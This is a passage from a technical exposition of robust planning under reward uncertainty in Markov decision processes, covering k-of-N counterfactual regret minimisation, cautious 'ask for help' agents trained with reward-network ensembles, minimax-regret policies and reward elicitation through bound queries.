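The best reply also makes it unnecessary to average the agent's policies. Let $v^*$ be the highest k-of-N score that any policy can reach. Each iteration evaluates the current policy on the worst of its $N$ draws, so the policy's average payoff is its k-of-N score, which can't exceed $v^*$. The best policy would average at least $v^*$ on those models, because the adversary chose them to lower a different policy's payoff. If the total regret grows more slowly than the number of iterations, the average shortfall from $v^*$ must shrink towards zero. Since no score can exceed $v^*$ to offset a low one, most policies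 must score close to $v^*$. For example, if the average shortfall is 0.01, at most a tenth of the policies can fall short by more than 0.1.

The formal guarantee therefore applies to an iteration chosen at random. With probability $1-p$, the policy from that iteration is within $\epsilon$ of the best k-of-N score, and Chen and Bowling's Theorem 2 bounds the total computing time by

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^2\Delta^2}{\epsilon^2}\cdot\frac{|I|^3|A|^3\,N\log N}{p^3}\right),$$

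where $\Delta$ is the range of a single reward and $|I|$ is the number of decision points. When only the rewards are unknown, $|I|$ is at most $|S|H$, and the bound grows as follows:

| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Twice as many states | 8 times as large |
| Twice the horizon | 32 times as large |
| Half the error $\epsilon$ | 4 times as large |
| Twice as many draws $N$ | Slightly more than twice as large |

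The bound doesn't depend on the size of the belief, and the number of iterations doesn't depend on $N$, so more draws only make each iteration slower.

But the constants are very large. For the doctor's three decision points, an error of 0.1 and a success probability of 0.9, the theorem requires about 22 billion iterations, while the linear programme solves the problem exactly in an instant. The bound shows that the computation doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem, but it is of little use for deciding when to stop. Chen and Bowling follow Johanson and colleagues in stopping whenever it is convenient, assuming that this is random enough.

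### Forgetting that does no harm

At the second visit, a Markovian policy ignores the first dose, as though the doctor had forgotten it. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. It creates a difficulty for this method because solvers for this type of game normally require perfect recall, in which a player remembers everything it has seen and done.

The requirement exists because CFR improves each decision point separately and relies on these local improvements adding up to a better policy. If a decision point combines several histories, CFR keeps one regret total for all of them, which can go wrong if an action is good after one history and bad after another. In the earlier problem with L and R and unknown transitions, action *a* earns 1 after L and 0 after R. The regret of *a* at *m* would then be an average over two situations where opposite actions are best, and their weights would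 depend on which model chance had picked.

Chen and Bowling rely on a result by Marc Lanctot and colleagues that CFR still works when a player forgets, provided four conditions hold, as they all do when rewards are unobserved.

1. *The forgotten information does not influence future rewards.* The reward for a dose at the second visit depends on the patient's current state, the dose and the reward function. The first dose affects the total, but it adds the same amount whichever dose the doctor chooses next, so it cancels out of the regrets. The condition would fail if the drug worked better after two equal doses in a row.
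2. *It does not influence future transition probabilities.* The Markov property ensures this when the transitions are known, but the condition fails when they are unknown.
3. *The adversary never knows it.* The adversary makes its only choice before the first visit, when there are no doses or later states to see. If it could choose the reward function after seeing the first dose, the current state would no longer tell the doctor enough about the rewards to expect.
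4. *The agent does not remember it later.* Once a Markovian policy has dropped the first dose, no later decision uses it. Suppose there were a third visit, at which the doctor looked up the first dose again and acted on it. The consequences of a dose at the second visit would then differ between patients whom the doctor had treated as identical.

Under these conditions, each action has the same regret in all histories that share a state and a time step, so one total per action is correct for all of them. CFR can therefore find a good enough Markovian policy without storing histories, whereas the earlier result on visit frequencies shows only that such a policy exists.

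### The diabetes test

Chen and Bowling tested the algorithm on a hypothetical patient with diabetes who injects insulin at three mealtimes in a day, so the horizon is 3. Each of the 9 states combines the patient's blood glucose with the size of the meal, and the 3 actions are insulin doses. A good policy keeps blood glucose moderate all day. The rewards followed independent Gaussian distributions. The transition probabilities were also uncertain, partly because of the shared insulin-sensitivity factor mentioned earlier.

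They computed policies for the 1-of-1, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 criteria and the best policy for the average model, then evaluated all four on over 10,000 sampled models. The k-of-N policies did better than the average-model policy at the low percentiles. The 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 policies differed noticeably, although both focus on the worst fifth of the draws. The 10-of-50 policy earned slightly more on the worst 20% of models and less on the good ones, as its sharper weighting of the percentiles would suggest.

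Because the transitions were uncertain, the test didn't cover the Markovian version of the algorithm. The results are good evidence that the algorithm optimises the criterion it is given. But the models used for evaluation came from the same belief as those used for planning, so the results don't show how a policy would perform if that belief were wrong.

### Tasks without a fixed horizon

Chen and Bowling's method stops after a fixed number of decisions and takes the belief as given. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) extended it to tasks that continue indefinitely and combined it with a belief learned by neural networks. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2021 and in a workshop version in 2023. The final version, with the same main experiments, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025.

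In a continuing task with known transitions and a discount factor below 1, the algorithm can use a stationary policy, so each state is a single decision point. The proof compares the current policy $\pi$ with any other stationary policy $\pi'$ through a known identity, the performance difference lemma. Let $v(\pi,r)=(1-\gamma)R(\pi,r)$ be the return rescaled to the size of a single reward, and let $g_r(s,a)$ be the regret of action $a$ in state $s$ on the same scale. Then

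$$v(\pi',r)-v(\pi,r)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,g_r(s,a),$$

where $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that $\pi'$ spends in $s$.

These shares depend on the transitions but not on the rewards, so they stay the same when the reward function changes between iterations. The regrets at each state therefore add up over the iterations with fixed weights. If no action's total regret in any state exceeds $C_T$ after $T$ iterations, the policy's total regret is at most $C_T/(1-\gamma)$. With uncertain transitions, the weights would change between iterations and this step would fail.

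Regret matching keeps $C_T$ below $2U\sqrt{|A|T}$, where $U$ is the largest possible size of a reward. Adding an allowance for the randomness of the draws gives the error bound

$$\varepsilon_T=\frac{2U\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}+4U\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/p)}{T}}.$$

With probability at least $1-p$, the best of the $T$ policies is within $\varepsilon_T$ of the highest k-of-N score. A policy chosen at random from the sequence is within $\varepsilon_T/q$ of that score with probability at least $(1-p)(1-q)$. The error $\varepsilon_T$ falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and doesn't depend on the number of states, although every iteration has to update every state.

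Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran only 100 iterations in their experiments. For a task with five actions and $\gamma=0.99$, this makes the first term of the bound about $45U$, which is uninformative because two rescaled returns can never differ by more than $2U$. Reducing that term to $0.1U$ would take about 20 million iterations. The support for using 100 comes from the experiments, where the return on the sampled reward functions levelled off quickly and varied little between runs.

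### A belief made of neural networks

The agent in these experiments learns in a familiar environment, where it sees rewards, and then acts in a new one, where it sees none. Many reward functions fit the observed rewards equally well but assign different rewards in the new situations. To represent these functions, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards. Each network started from different random weights and was trained on the examples in a different order. The researchers treated each network as a draw from the belief over reward functions, so 100 iterations with $N=20$ used every network once.

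This is a rough substitute for a Bayesian posterior, but it is useful because the networks' predictions are often similar on familiar inputs and different on unfamiliar ones. Even on unfamiliar inputs, the predictions tend to be similar for an action that has always given the same reward, because training can fit a constant without using any features of the input. A robust policy then prefers this action in unfamiliar situations, even though the agent was never told that it is safe.

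In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees handwritten letters or photographs of clothing instead.

Suppose 90% of the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a certain boot a "7", and the rest predict 0. The average prediction is 0.9, so an agent that maximises the mean answers "7". Under the 1-of-20 criterion, the lowest of the 20 predictions is 1 only if all 20 networks predict 1, which has probability $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. That is less than 0.25, so the agent asks for help. It would do so whenever more than about 7% of the networks predicted 0, whereas an agent that maximises the mean would ask only if more than 75% did.

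### How often the agent asked for help

In the all-images setting, Mohammedalamen and colleagues computed one policy for all 10,000 clothing images or all 20,800 letters and ranked the reward functions by the policy's average return across those images. In the single-image setting, they planned for each image separately.

| How often the agent asked for help | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20, one plan for all images | 29% | 6% |
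| 1-of-20, a separate plan for each image | 89% | 68% |
| Best action according to a single network | about 2% | about 1% |

The gap between the first two rows is large because an adversary with a separate plan for each image can pick a different network every time. With one plan for all images, it must pick a single network that is bad for the policy on average, and the policy's decisions may still match that network on many individual images. As with the starting distribution in the previous section, the right choice depends on what the guarantee is for. The first row suits an agent that will process thousands of images when the total is what matters, while the second suits one for which a mistake on a particular image would be unacceptable.

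When the 1-of-20 policy didn't ask for help with a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as *o*, *s* or *l*. On familiar digits, every policy answered correctly at least 96% of the time, and the most cautious one asked for help in about 2% of cases.

Two variants made the cautious action harder to find. The first had no help action. Naming digit $a$ earned $a+1$ if correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if not, so a correct "9" earned 10 and a wrong one lost 1.22. A blind guess has an average reward of −0.1 for every digit, but the reward varies much more for high digits. On clothing images, the robust policies chose lower digits than the other policies. The difference was smaller on letters.

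In the second variant, the input also showed whether help was available. The reward for asking was 0.05 if help was available and −1.22 if it wasn't. The robust policies asked more often than the others when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low digits instead. But they were less accurate on familiar images. With help available and a separate plan for each image, the 1-of-20 policy named 84% of digits correctly and asked for help with 10%, while the 10-of-10 policy, which maximises the mean, named 99% correctly.

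### Caution needs data

Mohammedalamen and colleagues then repeated the first task with noisy rewards and less training data. With 10% of the digits, the link between a stricter criterion and asking for help was even stronger than with the full set. With 1%, or 600 digits, a stricter criterion no longer made the agent ask for help more often with unfamiliar images. The networks had trained on too few examples for their predictions to agree that the help action always gives about the same reward, so it looked as risky as any other action.

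In this test, the agent with the least experience showed no caution, although it would seem to need caution most. An agent using robust planning can choose a safe action only if it can identify one from its belief. With very little data, it may therefore need to be told which actions are safe, but the method is meant to replace that kind of hand-written information.

### Driving past unfamiliar obstacles

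The last task involves a sequence of decisions. A car drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on either side, at a speed of 0 to 3 spaces per step. The driver sees only two spaces ahead, so at top speed the car moves one space farther than the driver can see. The reward is 1 for each space forward, with a penalty of 2 for each space in a ditch and of twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but afterwards they also appear on the road.

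The networks' training data contained no collisions on the road, but it contained clear evidence that driving fast there yields high reward. Some networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one in a ditch, and others predicted that it would matter little. The policies that maximised the mean almost always drove at full speed, as they had on the familiar road. With $N=20$ and smaller values of $k$, the policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds, although the method included no rule about speed or obstacles on the road.

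Building the belief took almost all the processor time. Training the 2,000 networks took about 833 hours, and 100 iterations of the game took about three minutes. Each iteration evaluated the policy separately under all $N$ reward functions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out that it would be faster to compute the policy's discounted state frequencies once and use them to evaluate it under every reward function.

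These experiments show that the method can produce cautious behaviour without task-specific safety rules, but they don't measure how the caution affects reward. The new environments had no true reward function, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues judged the policies by whether their behaviour looked sensible. If driving over the new obstacles were harmless, the slow drivers would have covered less distance without any benefit. The repeated runs also used the same 2,000 networks in a different order, so the small variation between runs is little evidence of what would happen with a freshly trained set.

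### Beyond tables of states

Mohammedalamen and colleagues name three limits of their method in the 2025 version. The implementation stores the policy in a table with an entry for each state, evaluates the policy exactly on every iteration, and assumes that the transitions are certain. The first two restrict the size of problem the method can handle. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, from May 2025, applied the approach to a task with far too many states for a table.

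In that task, a robot waters plants in a room of 10 × 10 cells but sees rewards in only one half. A neural network predicts the rewards in the other half. This worked well when both halves contained the same plants, but failed when the unobserved half also contained cacti, which the robot had never encountered. The robot watered them about as often as ordinary plants, although watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1.

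In the next experiment, the observed half contained both plants and cacti, and the other half added four plants of an unknown kind. The agent saw each kind as a code of three numbers, with five possible codes for the unknown plants. The robust version of the agent used 500 reward networks and an approximate form of the k-of-N algorithm:

| Kind of plant | Waterings per episode, one reward network | 5-of-10 policy, relative to that | 1-of-10 policy, relative to that |
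|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, observed half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Familiar, unobserved half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| Unknown, code 1,0,0 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| Unknown, code 1,1,1 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| Unknown, code 0,1,0 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

The robust policies watered unknown plants up to five times less often than the ordinary policy, and familiar ones somewhat more often. But the evidence that they are more cautious depends almost entirely on one code, 1,0,0, because the ordinary policy rarely or never watered the other four unknown plants. Even for 1,0,0, the ordinary policy's average of 4.01 waterings has a confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. The networks apparently treated 1,0,0 as an especially good plant because it is the opposite of the code for a cactus, 0,1,1. The extra watering of familiar plants is also hard to attribute to robustness alone,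 since the robust policies used hundreds of networks and the ordinary policy used only one.

The guarantee for continuing tasks assumes exact evaluation and a separate regret total for every state, so it doesn't extend to this approximate version. The 500 networks represent uncertainty only about the rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call certainty about the transitions a strong assumption. If the transitions are uncertain too, a sound algorithm apparently needs history-dependent policies again, and they expect that progress may require a weaker notion of regret.

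## Minimax regret and asking about the rewards

The k-of-N algorithm uses the regret of each action only for bookkeeping, but regret can also be the criterion for choosing a policy. The planner then judges a policy by how far it could fall short of the best policy for the true reward function, whichever that is. This regret is harder to compute than a policy's worst-case value, but it also shows how much the planner could still gain by asking someone about the rewards.

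### Loss against the best policy

The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ under $r$ is the best achievable expected return under $r$ minus the policy's own. Its *maximum regret* is the largest regret over the reward set, and a minimax-regret policy makes that as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',r)-R(\pi,r)\Big].$$

In the earlier choice among actions *a*, *b* and *c*, the best returns are 10 under $r_1$, 6 under $r_2$ and 2 under $r_3$. Subtracting each action's return from these gives its regrets:

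| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret under $r_1$ | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Regret under $r_2$ | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Regret under $r_3$ | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 22 | **5** | 8 |

Under the worst-case criterion, the agent chooses *c*, which guarantees 2 but earns 8 less than *a* if $r_1$ is true. Under minimax regret, it chooses *b*, though randomising lowers the maximum regret slightly. If the agent takes *a* with probability $x$ and *b* otherwise, its regret is $5(1-x)$ under $r_1$ and $22x+2(1-x)=2+20x$ under $r_3$. Both equal 4.4 at $x=0.12$, and the regret under $r_2$ is only 0.88. No policy has a lower maximum, because with a belief of 0.8 in $r_1$ and 0.2 in $r_3$, the average regret is 4.4 for *a* and *b* and 6.4 for *c*, and a policy's maximum regret can't be lower than its average.

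The two criteria also lead to different policies for the doctor's patient. The best achievable returns are 6.0 under $r_1$ and 3.8 under $r_2$. The policy with the lowest maximum regret gives a full first dose with probability 0.48. At the second visit, it gives the full dose if the patient is fit and the reduced dose if the patient is frail.

| Policy | Return under $r_1$ | Return under $r_2$ | Worst case | Maximum regret |
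|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 4.47 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.53 |

The policy with the best guarantee has a low return under $r_1$, where a doctor could have achieved a high one. This shortfall counts as a loss under minimax regret but not under the worst-case criterion. Changing all policies' returns by the same amount does not affect regret. If $r_2$ were 10 lower at every visit whatever the doctor did, the worst case would depend on $r_2$ alone, but every regret would stay the same.

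### Why the adversary's problem is harder

To find a policy's worst case, an adversary minimises $\mu^\top r$ over the reward set, where $\mu$ holds the policy's visit frequencies. This is a linear function of $r$, and duality handles it even if the set has millions of corners. To find a policy's maximum regret, the adversary must choose a reward function and also a rival policy that does well under it. With $g$ for the rival's visit frequencies, the adversary maximises

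$$g^\top r-\mu^\top r.$$

The problem is no longer linear because $g^\top r$ multiplies two unknowns. For a given $r$, the adversary picks the best rival, so the first term becomes $V^*(r)=\max_g g^\top r$. This function is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and it can therefore have separate local maxima at several corners of the reward set.

For example, suppose the doctor also considers every weighted average of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The policy with the lowest maximum regret has a regret of 1.53 at either end of this range and zero when the weight on $r_2$ is about 0.52, where it is optimal. An adversary that starts near the middle and climbs towards higher regret will reach one end without checking whether regret is higher at the other. It could check both ends here, but a larger reward set may have too many corners to check them all.

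Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when linear inequalities define the reward set, even if the transitions are known. The planner's side of the problem remains easy because maximum regret is convex in $\mu$. The adversary's side is also easy when the reward set is a short list of functions. The planner then solves one ordinary MDP for each reward function to find its best return, and a single linear programme to find the randomised policy with the smallest maximum regret.

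### Adding reward functions as needed

Regan and Boutilier exploit this by building a short list as they go. Each entry pairs a reward function $r_i$ with a policy that is optimal for it, whose visit frequencies are $g_i$. A *master programme* finds the best policy against the current list:

$$\min_{\mu\in\mathcal Q,\;\delta}\ \delta\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ r_i^\top g_i-r_i^\top\mu\quad\text{for every pair in the list,}$$

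where $\mathcal Q$ again contains the visit frequencies that satisfy the flow constraints. The method repeats three steps:

1. Solve the master programme. Its $\delta$ can't exceed the true minimax regret, because the list leaves out most reward functions.
2. Find the reward function and rival that give the new policy its largest regret over the whole set. The true minimax regret can't exceed this value, because a policy with that maximum regret exists.
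3. If the two values are equal, stop. Otherwise add the new pair to the list.

In the doctor's problem, suppose the list starts with $r_1$ and "full dose at both visits". The master programme returns that policy, with $\delta=0$. The adversary then finds $r_2$, under which the policy's regret is 3.4. With both pairs in the list, the master programme returns the randomised policy, with $\delta=1.53$. The adversary can't find a regret larger than 1.53, so the method stops after two rounds.

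Step 2 is where the hardness lies. Regan and Boutilier write it as a *mixed-integer programme*, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $V(s)$ be the rival's value in state $s$, and let $I(s,a)$ be 1 if the rival takes action $a$ there and 0 if it doesn't. In essence, the adversary solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{r,V,I}\quad & \sum_s p_0(s)V(s)-\mu^\top r\\
\text{subject to}\quad & V(s)\le r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+M\,(1-I(s,a)),\\
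& \sum_a I(s,a)=1,\quad I(s,a)\in\{0,1\},\quad Ar\le b.
\end{aligned}
$$

The constant $M$ is large enough that the first constraint has no effect for actions the rival doesn't take. For the action it does take, the constraint stops $V(s)$ from exceeding that action's value. This removes the product, because $V$ is linear in $r$ once the switches $I$ are set. But the switches can encode every deterministic policy, of which there are 19,683 in a problem with 9 states and 3 actions, and the solver may need to search through many of them.

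### Policies that are optimal for some reward function

The rival in the adversary's answer is always optimal for some reward function in the set. Otherwise the adversary could keep the reward function and pick a better rival. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call such policies *nondominated* and write $\Gamma$ for the set of them. When the doctor's reward function can be any weighted average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, four of the eight deterministic policies qualify:

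| Weight on $r_2$ | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.40 | Full dose at both visits |
| 0.40 to 0.52 | Full if fit, reduced if frail |
| 0.52 to 0.67 | Reduced first; then full if fit, reduced if frail |
| 0.67 to 1 | Reduced dose at both visits |

A planner that has computed $\Gamma$ no longer needs the mixed-integer programme. For each rival $g$ in $\Gamma$, it solves a small linear programme for the reward function that most favours $g$ over the current policy, and it keeps the rival with the largest advantage. Xu and Mannor had already used duality to put all the rivals into one large linear programme, and Regan and Boutilier also tried a more compact version. On random MDPs with 5 actions and 3 to 7 states, Xu and Mannor's version took more than 100 seconds when $\Gamma$ had over 1,000 members. The loop took about a tenth as long with small linear programmes as with mixed-integer programmes.

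Most of the computation then goes into finding $\Gamma$. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm for this, πWitness, starts a list with one optimal policy and looks for policies that are missing. For every listed policy, state and action, it considers taking that action once in that state and then returning to the policy. A linear programme searches for a reward function under which this deviation beats every listed policy. If one exists, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward function and adds the optimal policy to the list. While the list is incomplete, at least one such deviation exists, so the algorithm can't stop early.

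The number of states turned out to matter much less than the number of unknown reward parameters. With rewards that depended on two yes-or-no attributes of the state, $\Gamma$ grew only from 3.5 policies on average to 11.3 as the MDP grew from 4 states to 64. With 64 states and more unknown parameters, the averages over 20 problems were:

| Unknown reward parameters | Policies in $\Gamma$ | Time for πWitness |
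|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of the policies is often enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the planner could lose, under any of the possible reward functions, by choosing only from this list. Regan and Boutilier prove that a planner using the list finds a policy whose maximum regret is within $2\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. This bound can be tightened to $\varepsilon$, because using the list understates every policy's maximum regret by between 0 and $\varepsilon$. In problems with 256 states and six unknown parameters, the relative error fell below 2% after 500 policies. Those took under two hours to generate, and the planner could then compute minimax regret in less than 0.4 seconds.

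Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found $\Gamma$ faster by using the shape of the reward set. A policy is optimal for $r$ exactly when no change of a single action improves it. Each such condition is a linear inequality in $r$, so the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal form a polytope. These polytopes fill the reward set like tiles. The algorithm walks from tile to tile:

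1. Pick a reward function, solve the MDP and write down the inequalities that bound the tile around it.
2. For each side of the tile, use a linear programme to find a reward function just across it.
3. Solve the MDP there, and if the optimal policy is new, add it to the list and explore its tile in turn.

In the doctor's problem, the tiles are the four intervals in the table. Starting at $r_1$, the algorithm finds that "full dose at both visits" stays optimal up to a weight of 0.40. It then moves to a weight just above 0.40 and finds the next policy.

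Each linear programme in πWitness has a constraint for every policy found so far, so the later ones are slower. In the geometric method, their size depends only on the MDP and the number of unknown rewards, and the running time grows linearly with the size of $\Gamma$. Oh and Kim report savings of several orders of magnitude on larger problems. They also built an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the reward set and solves the MDP in each tile it enters. These are the average times that it and πWitness needed to bring the relative error below 5%:

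| States | Unknown reward parameters | Policies in $\Gamma$ | Random lines | πWitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 31 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 3.3 s | 109 s |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 22 s | 357 s |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 26 s | 243 s |

The random lines produced many more policies for the same accuracy, 730 against 72 in the last row. πWitness explores the most promising policies first, while Oh and Kim had no similar rule for choosing a line. A long list of policies slows the later regret computation, which matters if the planner has to repeat it many times.

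### Choosing what to ask

Regan and Boutilier intended the minimax-regret policy to be computed repeatedly. The agent learns nothing about the rewards by acting, so the planner asks a person about them before the agent starts. After each answer, the planner recomputes the policy, uses it to choose the next question, and stops when the maximum regret is small enough. If the maximum regret reaches zero, the policy is optimal for every reward function that remains possible, so further questions about the exact rewards can't improve it. Maximizing the worst-case value gives no such stopping rule, because a low guaranteed value may mean that the planner knows too little or that the true rewards are low. Regan and Boutilier also found that questions chosen using regret were more useful than those chosen using the worst case.

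A *bound query* asks whether the reward for a state and action is at least some number, such as "Is a full dose for a fit patient worth 2 or more?" Either answer adds a linear inequality to the description of the reward set. To choose the question, Regan and Boutilier use the *current-solution heuristic*:

1. For each state and action, find the gap between the highest and lowest rewards still possible.
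2. Multiply the gap by the current policy's visit frequency.
3. Ask about the pair with the largest product, with the midpoint of its gap as the bound.

The doctor's uncertainty about tumour control was of a kind that nobody could settle for years. Suppose instead that $r_1$ and $r_2$ represent two views that the patient might hold about side effects, and that the truth may be any weighted average of them. The heuristic then gives:

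| State and dose | Possible rewards | Gap | Visit frequency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, full | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1.24 | **2.47** |
| Fit, reduced | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Frail, full | −3 to 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Frail, reduced | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The most uncertain reward is for a full dose to a frail patient, but the current policy never gives one. So the doctor asks instead whether a full dose for a fit patient is worth at least 2. If the answer is yes, the weight on $r_2$ is at most 0.5, and recomputing the policy lowers the maximum regret from 1.53 to 0.16. If the answer is no, the maximum regret falls to 0.33. A single answer is this informative only because all the rewards in the example depend on one unknown weight.

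In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) tested the heuristic on a model of COACH, a system that helps people with dementia through everyday tasks such as handwashing. At each of 14 steps, the system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. Twelve numbers were unknown, including the value of finishing the task and the penalty for each kind of prompt. To keep the conversation moving, the planner had one second to compute minimax regret, which limited it to fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies.

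The limit matters less as the answers come in, because $\Gamma$ shrinks. The planner can drop a policy that was optimal only for reward functions the caregiver has just ruled out, and use the ten seconds before the next answer to find a better one. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm does this by finding the reward function for which the current list loses most and adding the policy that is optimal for it. It also gives an upper bound on the list's error, so the planner can reliably bound maximum regret.

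| | Fixed list | List updated after each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to reduce the bound to 20% of its initial value | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Final result | stuck near 18% after about 40 questions | optimal policy after about 60 questions |

Sixty questions is five for each unknown number, but the first twelve produced most of the improvement. The fixed list stopped improving because the bound includes the list's own error. Its policy may have been better than 18% suggests, but the planner could not prove it. The test also assumed accurate answers, and a tired caregiver may struggle to judge whether the penalty for one prompt is more than 3.7.

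Several researchers have looked for questions that are easier to answer or for more realistic assumptions about the answers. Regan and Boutilier, in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, developed heuristics for rewards that are sums of separate parts, such as one for finishing a task and one for avoiding delay. Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, assumed that a tutor can rank the individual rewards but can't put numbers on them. Their planner asks the tutor to compare sequences of rewards while it computes the policy. The thesis *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* questions the standard assumption that people judge risky options by their expected utility, since psychologists have strong evidence that people systematically deviate from it. An answer that reflects such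 a deviation could rule out the true reward function, which would make the planner's bound on its regret wrong.

### Preparing policies before the answers arrive

Sometimes the answers come just before the agent starts, too late to train staff or get a new protocol approved. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) let the planner prepare $k$ policies in advance and pick one when the true model becomes known. In the choice among *a*, *b* and *c*, preparing both *a* and *c* removes all regret, since *a* is best under $r_1$ and $r_2$ and *c* is best under $r_3$. If the planner could prepare only one action, *b* would be the best choice.

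Lutz and colleagues consider a finite list of models and only deterministic policies that ignore the time step. Their algorithm restricts the actions available in more and more states and abandons a branch when even a separately optimised policy for each model would have too much regret. In a maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 scenarios for the costs of labour and materials, it found the best single policy and proved it optimal in 9 seconds. An older exact method found an equally good policy but couldn't prove it optimal within five minutes. Across six kinds of problem, the biggest improvement came from adding a second policy, which reduced the regret to zero in two of them.

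They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single policy, but their proof uses models with different transitions. If only the rewards differ, as in the maintenance problem, the linear programme for a short list finds the best *randomised* policy efficiently. Finding the best deterministic policy is still hard, even with two reward functions. In the earlier problem of sorting numbers into two boxes, the best achievable return is 1 whichever box gives no reward, so minimising the maximum regret is equivalent to maximising the guaranteed return.

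### The dispute over regret

If the doctor's policy has a maximum regret of 1.53, no other policy could do better by more than 1.53, whichever reward function is true. Regan and Boutilier prefer judging a policy by its maximum regret to judging it by its worst case, because a policy is then penalized under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function. They trace the criterion to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

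One could object that the comparison is unfair because the rival earns 6.0 under $r_1$ and 3.8 under $r_2$ by using a different policy in each case, and choosing between them requires knowing the reward function. A doctor who can't ask anyone can't learn which reward function is correct, so the 1.53 measures an unavoidable loss. If the doctor can ask, 1.53 is the most that a complete answer could be worth, which helps in deciding whether to ask.

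Another objection concerns the alternatives that the planner counts. Add an action *d* that returns −20 under $r_1$ and $r_2$ but 12 under $r_3$:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret without *d* | 22 | **5** | 8 | |
| Maximum regret with *d* | 32 | 12 | **10** | 30 |

The best single action changes from *b* to *c*, even though *b* and *c* are unchanged and *d* is a terrible choice. The best randomised policy changes too, from taking *b* with probability 0.88 and *a* otherwise to taking *c* with probability 0.94 and *d* otherwise. Decision theorists call this a failure of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The worst case, the mean and CVaR don't have this problem, because each scores a policy by its own returns. The effect is hard to avoid in an MDP because the modeller partly chooses the list of actions. For example, a drastic treatment that no doctor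 would give without being certain of its benefit could still change which of two ordinary doses looks better.

A defender can reply that *d* is relevant because it raises the stakes if $r_3$ is true. This is a good reply if the planner may still learn whether $r_3$ is true, since it could then choose *d* and earn 12. If the planner can't learn this, the 12 is out of reach and shouldn't affect the choice between *b* and *c*.

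Like the worst-case criterion, minimax regret ignores probabilities. It can also be less safe. Under $r_3$, the mixture of *a* and *b* returns −2.4 on average, while *c* returns 2. A planner who must avoid a negative return should choose *c* despite its larger regret.

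## When memory becomes useful again

With known transitions, a Markovian policy can match any policy with memory as long as the agent gets no evidence about the rewards, the criterion depends only on expected returns, and the policy may randomise. If any of these conditions fails, a policy with memory can do better.

### When the agent sees its rewards

In the earlier problem with one state and two actions, $r_1$ pays 1 for the first action and $r_2$ pays 1 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that sees no rewards can guarantee 5 by mixing the actions equally. Grand-Clément shows how much better an agent can do if it sees each reward. It tosses a coin for its first action, which earns 1/2 on average. If it receives 1, it repeats that action forever. If it receives 0, it switches. From the second step on it always earns 1, so it guarantees

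$$\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=0.5+9=9.5.$$

This is consistent with the matching result, in which history includes only states and actions. The learner's visit frequencies depend on which reward function is true. Under $r_1$ the learner takes the first action 9.5 discounted times and the second 0.5 times, and under $r_2$ these numbers are reversed. No Markovian policy can match both, because it would have to take different actions under $r_1$ and $r_2$ without information about which is true.

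Seeing the reward would help the doctor too. A reduced first dose for a fit patient earns 1 under $r_1$ and 2 under $r_2$, so a doctor who saw that reward would know the right second dose. The guarantee would rise from 3.2 to 3.8. It can't go higher because 3.8 is the best achievable return under $r_2$.

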